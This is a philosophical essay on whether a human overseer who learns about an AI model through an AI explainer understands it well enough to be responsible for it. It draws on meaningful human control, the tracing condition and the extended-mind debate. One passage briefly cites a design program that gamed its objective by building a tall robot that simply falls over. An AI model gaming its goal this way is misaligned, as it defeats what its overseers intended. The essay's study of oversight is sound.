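# Whether understanding gained through AI tools and AI explainers can ground human responsibility

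## Why responsibility for an AI system requires that someone understand it

An AI system's overseer is the person who supervises, audits or approves it. She catches faults, and she is the person others can turn to if the system does harm. According to one influential account in the philosophy of technology, she can fill this second role only if she understands the system or is at least in a position to. Present-day AI models are hard to understand because engineers train them on data instead of writing their rules, so even the people who built a model often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Overseers have therefore begun to learn about models from other AI systems, which read a model's internal states, test it or summarise its behaviour. It is an open question whether understanding gained this way belongs to the overseer.

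Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort referral letters by urgency, and a senior doctor has to approve it. This is the target model, the system she is trying to understand. She cannot read its internals, so she reads a report from an explainer, an AI system that tells an overseer what the target model is doing or why. According to the report, the model ranks letters by symptoms, age and test results, as she would herself, so she approves it. Some months later a patient dies while waiting, and it emerges that the model had been ranking short letters lower whatever they contained. The family asks the doctor why. She can repeat the report and add that she had no reason to doubt it.

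### Control and the responsibility gap

Declaring that whoever signs is responsible would not be enough for the hospital, for reasons Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" had won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of it. They use it to mean control over an autonomous system that keeps some human morally responsible for what the system does. Some forms of legal liability require only that a person helped cause what happened. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and blaming someone who lacked these is unfair and may fail in court.

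A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no one meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps occur. Veluwenkamp (2022) mentions several who deny it, and points out that designers need an account of meaningful human control whether or not gaps occur, because they want the right person to have the control that responsibility requires.

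A person can take part in a system's operation without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Veluwenkamp describes a case closer to the doctor's, in which a person must accept or reject a system's recommendations but gets too little information to assess them. She does not know when to reject one, so it is hard to hold her responsible for failing to.

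Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow their account of the control that does matter from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* deals with ordinary human action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has ordinary causes. On their theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has guidance control over it. This requires that the mechanism behind her decision respond to reasons, so that in a good range of circumstances it would lead her to notice a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, does not meet this condition. The mechanism must also be her own, which rules out brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. She makes it her own by seeing, on good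 evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may have moral reactions to her because of them.

They illustrate ownership with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the coin is random, chose to rely on it, and cannot blame it afterwards. She doesn't know why it came down heads, but she understands what sort of device a coin is. The doctor is worse placed because, although she has an explanation for every ranking, she is mistaken about what sort of device she is using.

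Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions on systems. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The hospital's model fails this condition because it ranks patients by the length of a letter, which no doctor has a reason to do.

The tracing condition replaces the ownership condition. A system meets it if its actions can be traced back to at least one human who helps design, program, operate or deploy it and who (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may bring about, and (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for what the system does, given their role. The two philosophers want people along the chain who are able and willing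 to prevent harm, not just someone to blame after an accident.

### What the tracing condition leaves open

The condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system, even if nobody has understood it. An overseer who has the manual, the training and the time therefore cannot escape responsibility by not reading the manual. But the phrase is vague. The doctor had an explainer and could have asked it more questions, and the definition alone does not settle whether that put her in the position to understand her model.

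Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require much more of generals than their definition does. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that commanders can weigh all this in practice, and conclude that commanders need a sound understanding of what the weapons do and where they fail.

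Later writers have not fixed the required level of understanding either. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate the condition as "proper moral and technical understanding" by at least one relevant human. They give the example of a thermometer, which a person does not properly understand if she has no idea that mercury expands and contracts, or if the column moves at random. This condition is easy to meet for a thermometer, but it does not settle how much someone must understand about a neural network. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He answers that the framework is deliberately vague so that it can fit different uses. This vagueness leaves room for AI explainers, which offer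 laypeople something that resembles expert knowledge without expert training.

The condition also requires one person to meet both (a) and (b) at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited their machines are but do not feel responsible for their use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the machines because they lack training or experience. Between them, the programmers and commanders meet both requirements, but there is still a responsibility gap because no single person meets both. The same could easily happen in the hospital if the explainer's developers know which faults it tends to miss but expect hospitals to run their own checks, while the doctor knows that she will answer for the approval but overestimates the explainer.

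Fischer and Ravizza had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. To apply their theory to robots, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which a human acts. In support, they cite work that describes the mind as extending beyond the brain, including the 1998 paper in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that an outside tool can be part of a person's thinking. Yet they still locate the understanding in a human. Extending the mechanism to include machines matters more for explainers than for weapons, because if a machine can be part of how a person decides, it is fair to ask why it could not also be part of how she understands.

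### Understanding and merely knowing

A traveller can know that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by being told. Understanding seems to take more. The philosopher Alison Hills explains it by the abilities it brings. In her example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. To understand, she would have to be able to use that connection and draw inferences from it, which Hills calls cognitive control. Understanding why something happens, then, means grasping it well enough to explain it in one's own words and to say what would happen in new cases. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before.

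Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with an example that also shows the difference. An image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs had. Someone who knows only the classifier's record knows that it is accurate, but someone who understands it can also predict what it will do with a husky in the snow. If someone had similarly asked the doctor what her model would do with a one-line letter that described a severe symptom, she would have given the wrong answer, and the report would have supported it.

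Whether understanding is more than knowledge is among the most debated questions in the field, according to Morita (2024) in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. But the dispute matters less for an overseer than one might expect. Kareem Khalifa, a sceptic, accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", the sort that scientists use whenever they test hypotheses. He and Hills could therefore ask the doctor the same questions.

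A harder question is whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. An explainer's report works much like testimony, and Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. Hills's reason is that understanding is an ability, and people do not usually acquire abilities by hearing about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an apparent counterexample from Stephen Grimm. You are late, I ask why, you answer "traffic", and I seem to understand at once. This works because I already know about roads and cars. The doctor has that kind of background knowledge about symptoms but almost none about neural networks. "The model ranks by symptoms" seems to her as clear an explanation as "traffic", but she fills in the rest from what she knows about doctors, who do not sort patients by word count.

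Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. As Henk de Regt argued, the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Understanding something also differs from understanding a representation of it. A map of Manhattan is a way to understand the streets, but a bad map can be easy to read. Similarly, a doctor can understand a report without understanding what it describes.

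Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum and colleagues that shows how this affects responsibility. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant, April, on the recommendation of an accredited hiring tool. The tool is biased against Black women and gives no reasons, but Herbert has good grounds to think it fair. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not to blame, because he could not recognise what he was doing as discrimination. Kozlovski adds that he cannot answer for the decision either, and has become in effect a messenger for the tool's verdict. The usual remedy is to have the tool provide explanations. If its explanation is plausible but false, Herbert can give April reasons, but not the reasons she was rejected, so he is still a messenger. Only a faithful explanation, one that states what produced the system's behaviour, could change his position. Even that may not be enough,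 since Santoni de Sio wrote in 2024 that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps.

### Responsibility for an earlier choice

The doctor is not excused just because she did not understand her model. Philosophers of responsibility used the idea of tracing before anyone applied it to machines, and their standard case is the drunk driver. He is too impaired at the moment of the crash to meet the conditions for responsibility, but he met them earlier, when he chose to drink knowing that he would drive and might cause an accident. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If someone had drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

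Van den Hoven applies this to pilots, whose aircraft carry systems that swerve to avoid collisions. Before flying such an aircraft, a pilot is supposed to check that its systems will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check for him. If he could have checked but did not, and the system later stops him from avoiding a crash, he may be responsible for the crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the duty to users and operators in general, but they also limit it. No pilot can verify everything, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed and he did not, responsibility may pass to that person or to the designers. Designers, in turn, should give users a system that they can check without undue difficulty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, contains a related legal requirement.

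The doctor could claim that the explainer inspected the model on her behalf. But a careless mechanic can take the blame for a bad inspection, and an explainer presumably cannot, so we have to look to the people who built or chose it, who may never have heard of this hospital. Her earlier choice to rely on the explainer doesn't automatically make her responsible either. A drunk driver is responsible because he knew what drink does when he chose to drink, and she is likewise responsible only if she knew, or could have found out, how such reports go wrong. The duty to check has moved from the target model to the explainer, and it covers how often the explainer's accounts are right, for what kind of model, and who tested them.

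### Whose understanding it could be

The first of three possible answers is that the understanding is the human's. The doctor learns from the explainer as a student learns from a good teacher, and ends up able to explain the model and predict its behaviour herself. Stuart, a philosopher who writes about AI in science, gives this answer some support. He treats understanding as a matter of skills that someone has and is responsible for having. He says that no current or near-future algorithm has understanding, but that people can use algorithms to increase their own. If the doctor gets this far, the tracing condition does not need to change.

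The doctor might instead be able to answer every question with the explainer open but hardly any without it. One could then hold that she and the explainer understand the system together. But the tracing condition rejects this kind of division between people, where programmers have the technical grasp and commanders accept the blame. The view would therefore need an argument that the explainer is part of the doctor's thinking in a way that a programmer is not part of a commander's. Clark and Chalmers are relevant here because they argue that tools can be part of a person's thinking.

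It is also possible that no one understands the model. The doctor may repeat the explainer's text without being able to use it to predict what the model will do with the next odd letter. In that case, she does not meet part (a) of the tracing condition. There is then a responsibility gap, even though she signed the approval form, unless someone else meets both parts or responsibility traces back to an earlier choice by a person who knew what they were relying on.

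## Otto's notebook and whether a tool can be part of a person's mind

The doctor and her explainer could understand a model together only if the explainer were part of her thinking, much as her memory is. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that a tool can be part of someone's thinking, a thesis philosophers call extended cognition. The paper discusses simple tools, such as a notebook, and is mainly about beliefs. An explainer writes new text whenever someone questions it, and an overseer needs understanding as well as beliefs, so it takes further argument to show that the thesis applies to the doctor and her explainer.

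### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so it helps them think as well as move the shape. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if turning shapes with the implant counts as thinking, turning them with the button should too, since the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that if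 part of the world works as a process we would readily call part of a person's thinking if it happened in her head, then it is part of her thinking.

Clark and Chalmers use another case for beliefs, because a belief can last for years, whereas turning a shape takes only a moment. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this was the address before she recalled it, just as everyone believes many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he finds the address there and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what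 memory does for Inga.

Many people reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address itself when he looked. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could also describe Inga as believing that the address is in her memory and then looking it up there. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory, so the extra step explains nothing in his case either.

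Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. Since the two men are the same inside but act on different addresses, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the men have different beliefs, and that the difference lies in their notebooks.

Not everything a person can look up is one of her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear:

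- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They have doubts about the last of these, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without ever accepting them, but they regard the other three as crucial. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the argument, explains what automatic acceptance means. The person should not usually scrutinise the information as she would other people's opinions, and should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. By this standard, he says, Google on a mobile phone does not count. Other people usually don't either, although the 1998 paper allows that a waiter at a person's favourite restaurant might hold her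 beliefs about her favourite meals.

### Depending on a tool and having it as a part

In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could extend beyond the brain and body but deny that anyone has shown that it does. They and other critics say the argument for extended thinking confuses coupling with constitution. Lassiter and Kagan, who think this charge fails, describe the supposed mistake in *The coupling-constitution fallacy* (2013) as a step from "x is coupled to y" to "x and y constitute z". A lamp depends on a power station, for example, but the power station is not part of the lamp. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa put the charge as a riddle, asking why the pencil thought that two and two make four and giving as Clark's answer that it was coupled to the mathematician.

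Clark replies that nobody claims a notebook thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't either, but it can still be part of a system that thinks. This answers the riddle but not the whole objection, because it leaves open which of the many things a thinker depends on are parts of her thinking. Clark decides this by the role a thing plays in guiding what a person says, infers and does, while Adams and Aizawa look at how the thing works internally.

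Adams and Aizawa think that a brain and a notebook work too differently to be classed together. They argue that printed words mean something only because people have agreed on their meaning, while brain states have their own meaning. They add that human memory follows regular patterns, such as remembering the first and last items on a list best, and a notebook does not. Clark points out that someone who pictures overlapping circles to solve a logic problem is thinking, even though the meaning of the circles is a convention. He also suspects that processes within the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from Otto's use of his notebook. Clark answered his critics again in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), and Adams and Aizawa defended their view against him again in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010).

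Robert Rupert offers a more modest alternative called embedded cognition. Toon quotes him in *Where is the understanding?* as saying that thinking depends very heavily, and in ways nobody had expected, on tools and surroundings. But Rupert keeps the thinking itself inside the person. His view explains why Otto needs his notebook and avoids the claim, which many people find strange, that the notebook is among Otto's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers concede that their use of "belief" may not be the ordinary one, but they recommend it because it groups together things that explain behaviour in the same way.

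Keith Butler objected that tools are not part of a person's mind because her brain always has the final say. Clark replies by applying the same test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes make the final choice, the rest of the brain would not count as part of the mind, and neither would the person's stored knowledge. So having the final say cannot be what makes something part of a mind. It may still matter for oversight, though, because a hospital gives the doctor the final say so that someone can answer for the decision.

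### From beliefs to understanding

Even if Otto believes what is in his notebook, he may not understand it. Clark discusses an example from Terry Dartnall, who imagined having a chip in his head that contained a treatise on nuclear physics. The chip would not give him knowledge of nuclear physics, and the treatise might even be in a language he could not read. Clark compares this with learning a Latin text by heart without knowing Latin, which he thinks can count as gaining some kind of knowledge. This may be a good defence of extended belief, but it does not help with understanding, because someone who recites Latin she cannot read does not understand it.

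Suppose Otto copies into his notebook that the hospital's model ranks letters by symptoms, age and test results. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, he now believes it. If someone asks him what the model will do with a one-line letter that describes a severe symptom, he finds no answer in the notebook. He could add one, but he would then need another entry for the next question. The notebook meets all four conditions, but he still lacks the abilities that define understanding.

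Toon still thinks that understanding can extend into the world, and he uses a different case to show it. He follows Stephen Grimm, who says that grasping a principle means at least being able to apply it to the world and to anticipate how changing one quantity would change the others. In Toon's example, Tom asks his friend Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, why planes experience Dutch roll, a combined swaying and rolling motion that turbulence can set off. The equations fill a page of the lecture notes for a graduate course at MIT. Barbara remembers the principles but can't work out in her head how they apply to the plane. She writes down simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane with arrows around the wings, and then sketches the plane again a moment later. If Tom asks what would happen with swept-back wings, she can work that out too, as long as she has pen and paper.

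Toon says that we would not hesitate to call this understanding, and that some of the grasping happens on the page. He compares it with multiplying 567 by 843, which most people cannot do in their heads but can do on paper by breaking it into small steps. Scientists constantly depend on diagrams, graphs and equations, so if we required them to understand without these aids, we might have to conclude that they understand much less of the world than we think. Barbara is invented, and Toon accepts that it would take empirical work to find out whether real scientists think as she does. But the example is plausible, and it avoids the problem with Otto because Barbara, unlike him, can answer new questions.

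Toon does not count every kind of access as understanding. Someone who follows a procedure by rote, with or without a tool, does not understand it, because she cannot cope when the circumstances change. Toon also says that the conditions for extended understanding must be at least as strict as those for extended belief. Tom does not understand Dutch roll just because he is at a computer and has the address of the MIT course, even if he could work through the course given enough time. He cannot easily get at what he needs, doesn't automatically accept what he finds, and would answer slowly and hesitantly. He may still be in a position to understand Dutch roll, which is all the tracing condition requires. An overseer with a good explainer and plenty of time may be in Tom's situation, and could then be responsible for not using it.

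Rupert's followers can accept everything Toon says about Barbara's behaviour. They would call her understanding a mixture of thinking in the head and useful marks on paper. If understanding is an ability, they could also say that the ability is Barbara's and that pen and paper are only the circumstances in which she exercises it. Which description is right makes no difference to responsibility, because Barbara is the one who understands in both.

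The doctor's case is harder because her explainer does more of the work than Barbara's paper does. Barbara supplies the theory and records her work on paper. The doctor supplies the questions, and the explainer supplies the account of the model, applies it to each new letter and chooses the words. Barbara would still know the principles of flight without paper, whereas the doctor would be left with a sentence or two about symptoms if she lost the explainer.

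A defender of extended cognition could reply that the doctor and the explainer can together answer questions about new letters, and that it does not matter which of them produces the answers. Adams and Aizawa's riddle would then apply to the doctor. She would understand the model because she was coupled to a machine that could predict it, much as the pencil was supposed to do arithmetic because it was coupled to a mathematician. If she only types in the family's questions and reads out the answers, the pair can answer new questions, but her own part is as mechanical as following a procedure by rote. She would be closer to Barbara if she could tell which questions were worth asking, notice when two answers conflicted, and infer from several answers how the model would treat a letter she had not asked about.

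### The four conditions applied to an explainer

Otto consults his notebook all day, whereas the doctor may open the explainer only when she approves the model and again at a yearly review. Clark and Chalmers say we would be much less likely to credit Otto with a lasting belief if he had looked something up once in a guidebook, and the doctor's use is closer to that case. An overseer who monitored a model every day with the explainer open would be using it more as Otto uses his notebook.

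The doctor also needs access to the explainer whenever its information would be useful. Clark and Chalmers accept that Otto showers without his notebook, since Inga also loses access to her memories when she sleeps. But they say there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when he needed it. The doctor has the explainer at her desk, but she may not have it when the patient's family or a court asks her why the patient waited.

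Automatic acceptance is probably the easiest condition for an AI explainer to meet, because the explainer writes fluently, and in familiar medical terms, about a subject she knows little about.

Earlier acceptance is the hardest condition to meet. Otto accepted each entry before he wrote it down, but the doctor first sees the explainer's sentences when they appear on her screen. She may have decided that the explainer is generally reliable, but that doesn't mean she had already accepted what it now reports. Clark and Chalmers have doubts about this condition, so she might be able to drop it. But they also leave open whether a person believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it. An explainer makes that question harder because its text doesn't exist until she asks for it, and if it would give a different answer tomorrow, it is hard to say what she believed today.

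### Automatic trust and checking

A hospital could deal with some of these problems by giving the doctor constant access to the explainer and having her use it every day. This would not satisfy the trust condition, which conflicts with her job. Clark says Otto must not feel he has to check and double-check what he reads. If someone tampered with the notebook, and Otto noticed and grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Clark uses this as a test, on which the less a person guards against being deceived by a source, the more the source works like something inside her.

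The doctor, however, has a duty to check her explainer. If she does, it is an outside source like a colleague, and she can claim only the understanding she has gained from it. If she accepts its reports without checking, it may be part of her thinking, but then its mistakes become hers, as the wrong address became Twin Otto's, and she has no reason to look for them. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Someone who accepts everything automatically will over-rely whenever the system makes a mistake, so the explainer that best fits the thesis may be the least useful for oversight.

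Kim Sterelny made a related objection before AI explainers were under discussion. Notebooks and maps are in a space we share with other people, who may tamper with them or try to deceive us. The parts of a body have evolved to cooperate, so a person has less need to check what she remembers than what she reads. Clark replies that people also rely on a great deal outside their heads without checking it. Viewers of a short film clip often miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else, and he thinks this happens because the brain sensibly treats the scene as a stable store of information. Stage magicians take advantage of this. If Otto does not worry about forged entries, Clark says, perhaps his notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

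That is fair to say of Otto, who writes his own entries and has used the notebook for a long time. The doctor has no comparable experience with explainers, and an explainer can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Clark also measures how much people actually check a source, and rejects the suggestion that he should instead measure their vulnerability to deception. This may be a good way to decide what belongs to someone's mind, but an overseer's duty depends on how much she ought to check, and her habits do not determine that.

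### Attempts to keep both

Perhaps trust and checking can happen at different times. The doctor could test the explainer thoroughly and rely on it afterwards, as the pilot checks his aircraft before he flies it. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, argues that one early check is not enough when the tool is an AI system. He would add a fourth condition, maintainability, to the usual three. It requires that the human remain able to judge whether the tool is still worth using, and to stop using it if it is not. Without it, the other conditions would describe human control only at a single moment. He illustrates the danger with an experiment by David Ha, in which a program had to redesign a two-legged robot so that it could get from one point to another. The program made the robot so tall that it could cover the distance by falling over.

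Oliveira's condition reduces the conflict, because a person can keep the ability to check without using it all the time. But the doctor can hardly be sure she still has this ability unless she sometimes uses it, and whenever she does, she treats the explainer with the caution that, for Clark, puts a tool outside the mind. She also needs a way to check that does not depend on the same explainer.

Others doubt that smooth, trusting use shows that a tool belongs to its user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, say that the usual conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind assume the tool is passive. If someone uses a pencil without noticing it, it is probably doing what she intends. They cite Clowes and Wheeler, who argue that this no longer holds with AI, and give the example of a smart tennis racket. A player may feel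 completely in control while the racket anticipates her movements and changes her stroke in ways she isn't fully aware of. If the same is true of explainers, a doctor who finds hers effortless to use has learned nothing from that about whether it is right.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think working with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook, though not quite the same. They still count what the AI contributes as part of the person's own creative process. In their opening example, a speaker is looking for a word to describe a philosopher's prose, and accepts a colleague's suggestion of "abstruse". The word becomes the speaker's own because the speaker can tell that it is the right one. The doctor cannot recognise the right explanation of a neural network in this way. An explanation may sound right to her, but the false report about symptoms also sounded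 right.

In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that we should treat AI as part of a person's own cognition and look for safety in how the two check and regulate each other, which they call cognitive co-regulation. They warn against "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without thinking about it. Under their proposal, people would still set goals, interpret the context and make value judgements, while AI would handle large-scale pattern-finding and inference. The system would have to give reasons, signal its uncertainty and draw on different sources.

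This is sensible advice for designers, but it avoids the conflict by giving up automatic trust, and they themselves distinguish the result from extended cognition. They also suggest measuring the coupling by how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. This measure would need careful interpretation, because a doctor who never disagrees with her explainer may have a very good explainer or may have stopped judging for herself.

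In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, it would be pointless to ask overseers to think without tools. But the fact that people readily absorb tools into their thinking does not show that they should absorb a particular tool.

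Barbara's case offers a better solution. Toon applies the trust condition for belief to understanding as well, but Barbara does not simply accept whatever is on the page. She inspects her equations and crosses out terms too small to matter, and if a sketch looked wrong, she would presumably redraw it. It would be odd to say that the paper stopped being part of her thinking when she corrected it. If understanding can extend into tools at all, it may not require automatic trust, and checking may be part of how someone understands.

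Barbara can check her work because she knows the theory. The doctor does not know the theory of neural networks, but she can still test the explainer's report against the model, and for that she only needs to know about patients. She can write a dozen referral letters, use the report to predict how the model will rank them, and then run the model. If her predictions kept coming true, including for odd letters, she could say what the model does in new cases. She would then be well on the way to meeting the tracing condition, whether or not the explainer was part of her mind. With the hospital's model, a single short letter about a severe symptom could have shown her that the report was wrong.

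## Wearable AI devices that change what a person can be blamed for

A tool can change what others may fairly blame a person for, whether or not it is part of her mind. A short-sighted driver wearing her glasses cannot excuse missing a stop sign by saying it was a blur. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask whether AI devices could go further and change whether their user is someone others can hold responsible at all. They discuss a series of invented people who wear or carry such devices. Most of the devices do not exist yet, though the technology for many does.

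Telakivi and colleagues call the devices AI-extenders, a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019). An extender is something outside the body, possibly just software, that is so closely coupled to a person's thinking that she loses all of its benefit, or more, when she has to do without it. An AI-extender is an extender that uses AI. Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question it when things are going well. She navigates the city very competently with the app but would have almost no navigation skills without it.

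Unlike the notebook argument, this definition does not require automatic trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relies on this difference. It argues that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended" by the notebook argument's older standard, because its users should not accept its output automatically. The model could still be an AI-extender, so the doctor could check her explainer and be extended by it at the same time.

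### Riku's helmet and Jari's memories

Telakivi and colleagues adapt a definition of moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. Someone is a moral agent if and only if she can make free choices, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation. These abilities may be more or less reliable, and they may work in some situations and fail in others, so a person can be a moral agent in one part of her life and not in another.

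Riku cannot recognise other people's emotions. He often upsets people without noticing, so he never considers what to do about it, although he very much wants to. He gets a smart helmet that detects signs of emotion in faces, movements and tone of voice, and over time he learns to use its readings when deciding how to act. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that others can now hold him responsible in some kinds of social situations where they could not before. If the helmet shows that he has hurt a friend's feelings, he can no longer say that he didn't know.

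The helmet only gives Riku facts, such as that his friend is upset. He already knows what it is to be upset and wants to treat people well. The doctor is in a similar position, because she cares about her patients and knows what a delay can do to them, but lacks facts about the model. An accurate explainer could make her answerable for an approval that she would otherwise have given blindly. However, people can tell Riku when the helmet has misread them, while the doctor gets no such correction unless she tests the model.

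Telakivi and colleagues describe the case of Jari, who buys a memory enhancer. At first it works, and he enjoys recalling incidents he had long forgotten. Then it malfunctions and gives him vivid images of events that never happened, much as chatbots sometimes make up facts. He forms false beliefs about his own past and the people around him, and acts on reasons that would never have moved him before. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he can no longer deliberate properly and that the device has undermined his status as a moral agent.

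Telakivi and colleagues treat Jari as exempt from blame, which may be too strong. Philosophers distinguish excuses, such as a mistake or coercion, from exemptions, such as extreme immaturity or a serious mental disorder. An excuse clears someone of a particular act, whereas an exemption means that she is not a proper target of blame at all. People do not usually stop being moral agents when they are misinformed, so Jari may just have a very good excuse. Much depends on how extensive his false memories are. The doctor was wrong about one model, which gives her an excuse at most. She would be closer to Jari if she had learned about every system in the hospital from the same faulty explainer and no longer knew any other way to find out about them.

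The other characters illustrate the rest of the definition. Mari has a severe personality disorder that impairs her capacity for free choice, and a shirt that improves her impulse control restores that capacity. Lisa is depressed and cannot bring herself to do what she has decided to do, so she wears a pump that releases mood-raising chemicals at critical moments. Telakivi and colleagues admit that motivation is harder to supply than information. Reko lets an app plan his days until his choices are really the app's. Sari hands over her hard moral decisions to a "moral enhancer", then loses the will to follow its prompts because they do not feel like her own. Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, has a smartwatch that warns him of anxiety attacks in time for him to calm down. He used to win praise for controlling himself with great effort, and it is unclear whether he deserves as much now that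 it is easy.

Reko, Jari and Sari all chose their devices. Telakivi and colleagues say that what we can demand of these users depends on that choice and on whether they knew the risks, much as a drunk driver's responsibility depends on his decision to drink. But they add that such devices become harder to refuse once a society relies on them, and harder to give up once the skills they replaced have weakened. A doctor whose hospital requires her to use a particular explainer has even less choice.

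### Counting the device in or out

Telakivi and colleagues point out that we describe these cases differently. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but we are more inclined to say that Jari is a moral agent with a piece of technology getting in his way. Both cases involve a person and a device that does part of his thinking, so it is not obvious why the helmet should count as part of the agent when the memory enhancer does not.

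Telakivi and colleagues answer that what makes up a thinking system and what makes up an agent are separate questions. Explaining Jari's thinking means identifying the processes that produce his beliefs, which may well include the enhancer on the same terms as Riku's helmet. Explaining Jari as an agent means establishing whether he controls what he does and can answer for it. They suggest identifying the capacities that make someone a moral agent, then counting whatever provides them as part of the agent. Riku's helmet would count because it provides one of these capacities, but Jari's enhancer would not because it damages one.

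A brain tumour that changes a woman's character is inside her skull and directly affects her thinking, but her family may still see it as something that happened to her. So a thing can be physically part of an agent's thinking without being part of the agent.

The problem with this test is that it depends on how things turn out. Jari's enhancer would have been part of him while it worked and stopped being part of him when it began to misfire, so he could take credit for everything he remembered correctly and disown the rest. The doctor could likewise say that she understood the model whenever the explainer was right and that a machine had misled her whenever it was wrong. The patient's family would not accept this, and we don't treat ordinary memory this way either. If Inga misremembers the museum's address, the mistake is hers. Clark and Chalmers treat errors and successes alike, since on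 their view the wrong address in Twin Otto's notebook is his belief just as the right one would have been.

Telakivi and colleagues also discuss Michael Wheeler's suggestion for avoiding the problem, which is to treat the risky devices as embedded rather than extended. They cite a reply from Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who say that the hard questions about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation stay the same whichever label we choose. That seems right for the doctor. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew or could have found out about the explainer, not on whether we call it part of her.

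### One extended agent or two partners

It matters whether there is one agent or two. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A for a person and E for an extender. A[E] is the person extended by the device, still one individual but with more abilities, while A+E is a collective of the two. They distinguish these two arrangements from cases where E replaces A and cases where A learns to do what E does and no longer needs it.

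Hernández-Orallo and Vold use machine translation to illustrate the differences between outsourcing a task, learning from a machine and being extended by it. Someone who sends off a novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the job. If she studies the result and picks up some elegant turns of phrase, she has learned from the machine. If she knows a little of both languages and works with the translator regularly, noticing where it fails and correcting sentences that make no sense, the two may do better than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count this as extension.

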